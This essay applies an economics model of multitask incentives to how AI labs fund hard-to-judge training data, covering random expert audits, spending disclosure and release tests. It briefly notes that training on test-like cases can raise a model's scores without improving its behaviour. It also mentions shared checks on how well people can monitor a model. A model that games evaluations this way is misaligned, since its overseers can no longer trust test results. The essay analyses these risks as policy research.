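A lab could reserve part of its budget for tasks that are hard to judge. It could go further and give those tasks to separate staff. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to put the most easily measured duties in one job and the rest in another, with strong bonuses only for the first. For example, one team might improve benchmark scores while another, whose pay doesn't depend on scores, collects expert feedback on research plans.

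A reserved budget would protect the second team's time and money, but its managers would have to avoid spending it on tasks that are expensive but easy to check. The two teams also train the same model, so one team's training could undo the other's. The externality would remain too, because the lab still decides how large to make the budget.

Expert audits of random samples can make neglected quality measurable. Suppose a vendor saves $300 on a task by giving its expert three fewer hours. The lab has its own experts examine 5% of tasks, and they find fault with 60% of rushed tasks but also, mistakenly, with 10% of careful ones. If the penalty for a faulty task is $F$, rushing costs the vendor an additional

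$$0.05 \times (0.6 - 0.1) \times F$$

on average. The penalty has to be at least $12,000 to make rushing unprofitable, about 11 times the price of a $1,050 task. A careful vendor would still lose an average of $60 per task to mistaken penalties and would presumably raise its prices to match. With auditors who catch 90% of rushed tasks and wrongly fault only 5% of careful ones, the penalty could fall to about $7,100 and the careful vendor's loss to $18.

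The audits are cheap. If each takes two hours at $100 an hour, checking 5% of tasks adds $10 to the average cost of a task. Their value depends mainly on whether the auditors can judge the work reliably, which is least certain for the tasks that most need auditing. A lab can also judge its own data team partly on what independent experts find when they audit a random sample of the model's answers.

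If a lab published its spending by type of task, outsiders could see whether it was neglecting hard judgments. Labs already publish some documents of this general kind, such as the framework OpenAI (2026) released in May to explain how its safety practices fit California's transparency law for frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A spending report could give broad totals without revealing which fields a lab was buying data in.

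Shares of spending can mislead, so a report would need to include absolute amounts and hours of expert time. Labs would also have to agree on what counts as hard to judge. If regulators or investors rewarded a high figure, labs would have a reason to classify as many tasks as possible as hard to judge. Disclosure would be more useful if auditors could check a sample of the tasks behind each total.

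Release tests that need hard judgments would affect a lab's incentives most directly, because a team that wants to release on time has to care about anything that can stop the release. OpenAI already uses such tests for conduct, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of the model. In a similar test for professional work, experts might examine research plans or legal analyses in full, without a rubric, and compare them with the previous model's.

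Such a test could also cover consistency, since a model that gives good legal advice nine times out of ten may score well on average and still be unsuitable for clients. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and coauthors have proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

Tests can distort effort too. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A lab might do something similar without meaning to cheat, by training on cases that resemble the test. Anthropic found in experiments with ethical dilemmas that such training can improve test results without improving behavior elsewhere. The test makers would therefore need to keep the tasks secret and pay experts to replace them often.

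A lab that tests its own model can also lower the standard when a rival is about to release something better. Outside experts would be harder to influence, and a lab would lose less by waiting if every lab had to meet the same standard. OpenAI's proposal for shared checks would be a step in this direction, but it leaves open both the threshold and how a lab would pass. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, so a lab could pass it without any expert judging the quality of the model's open-ended work.
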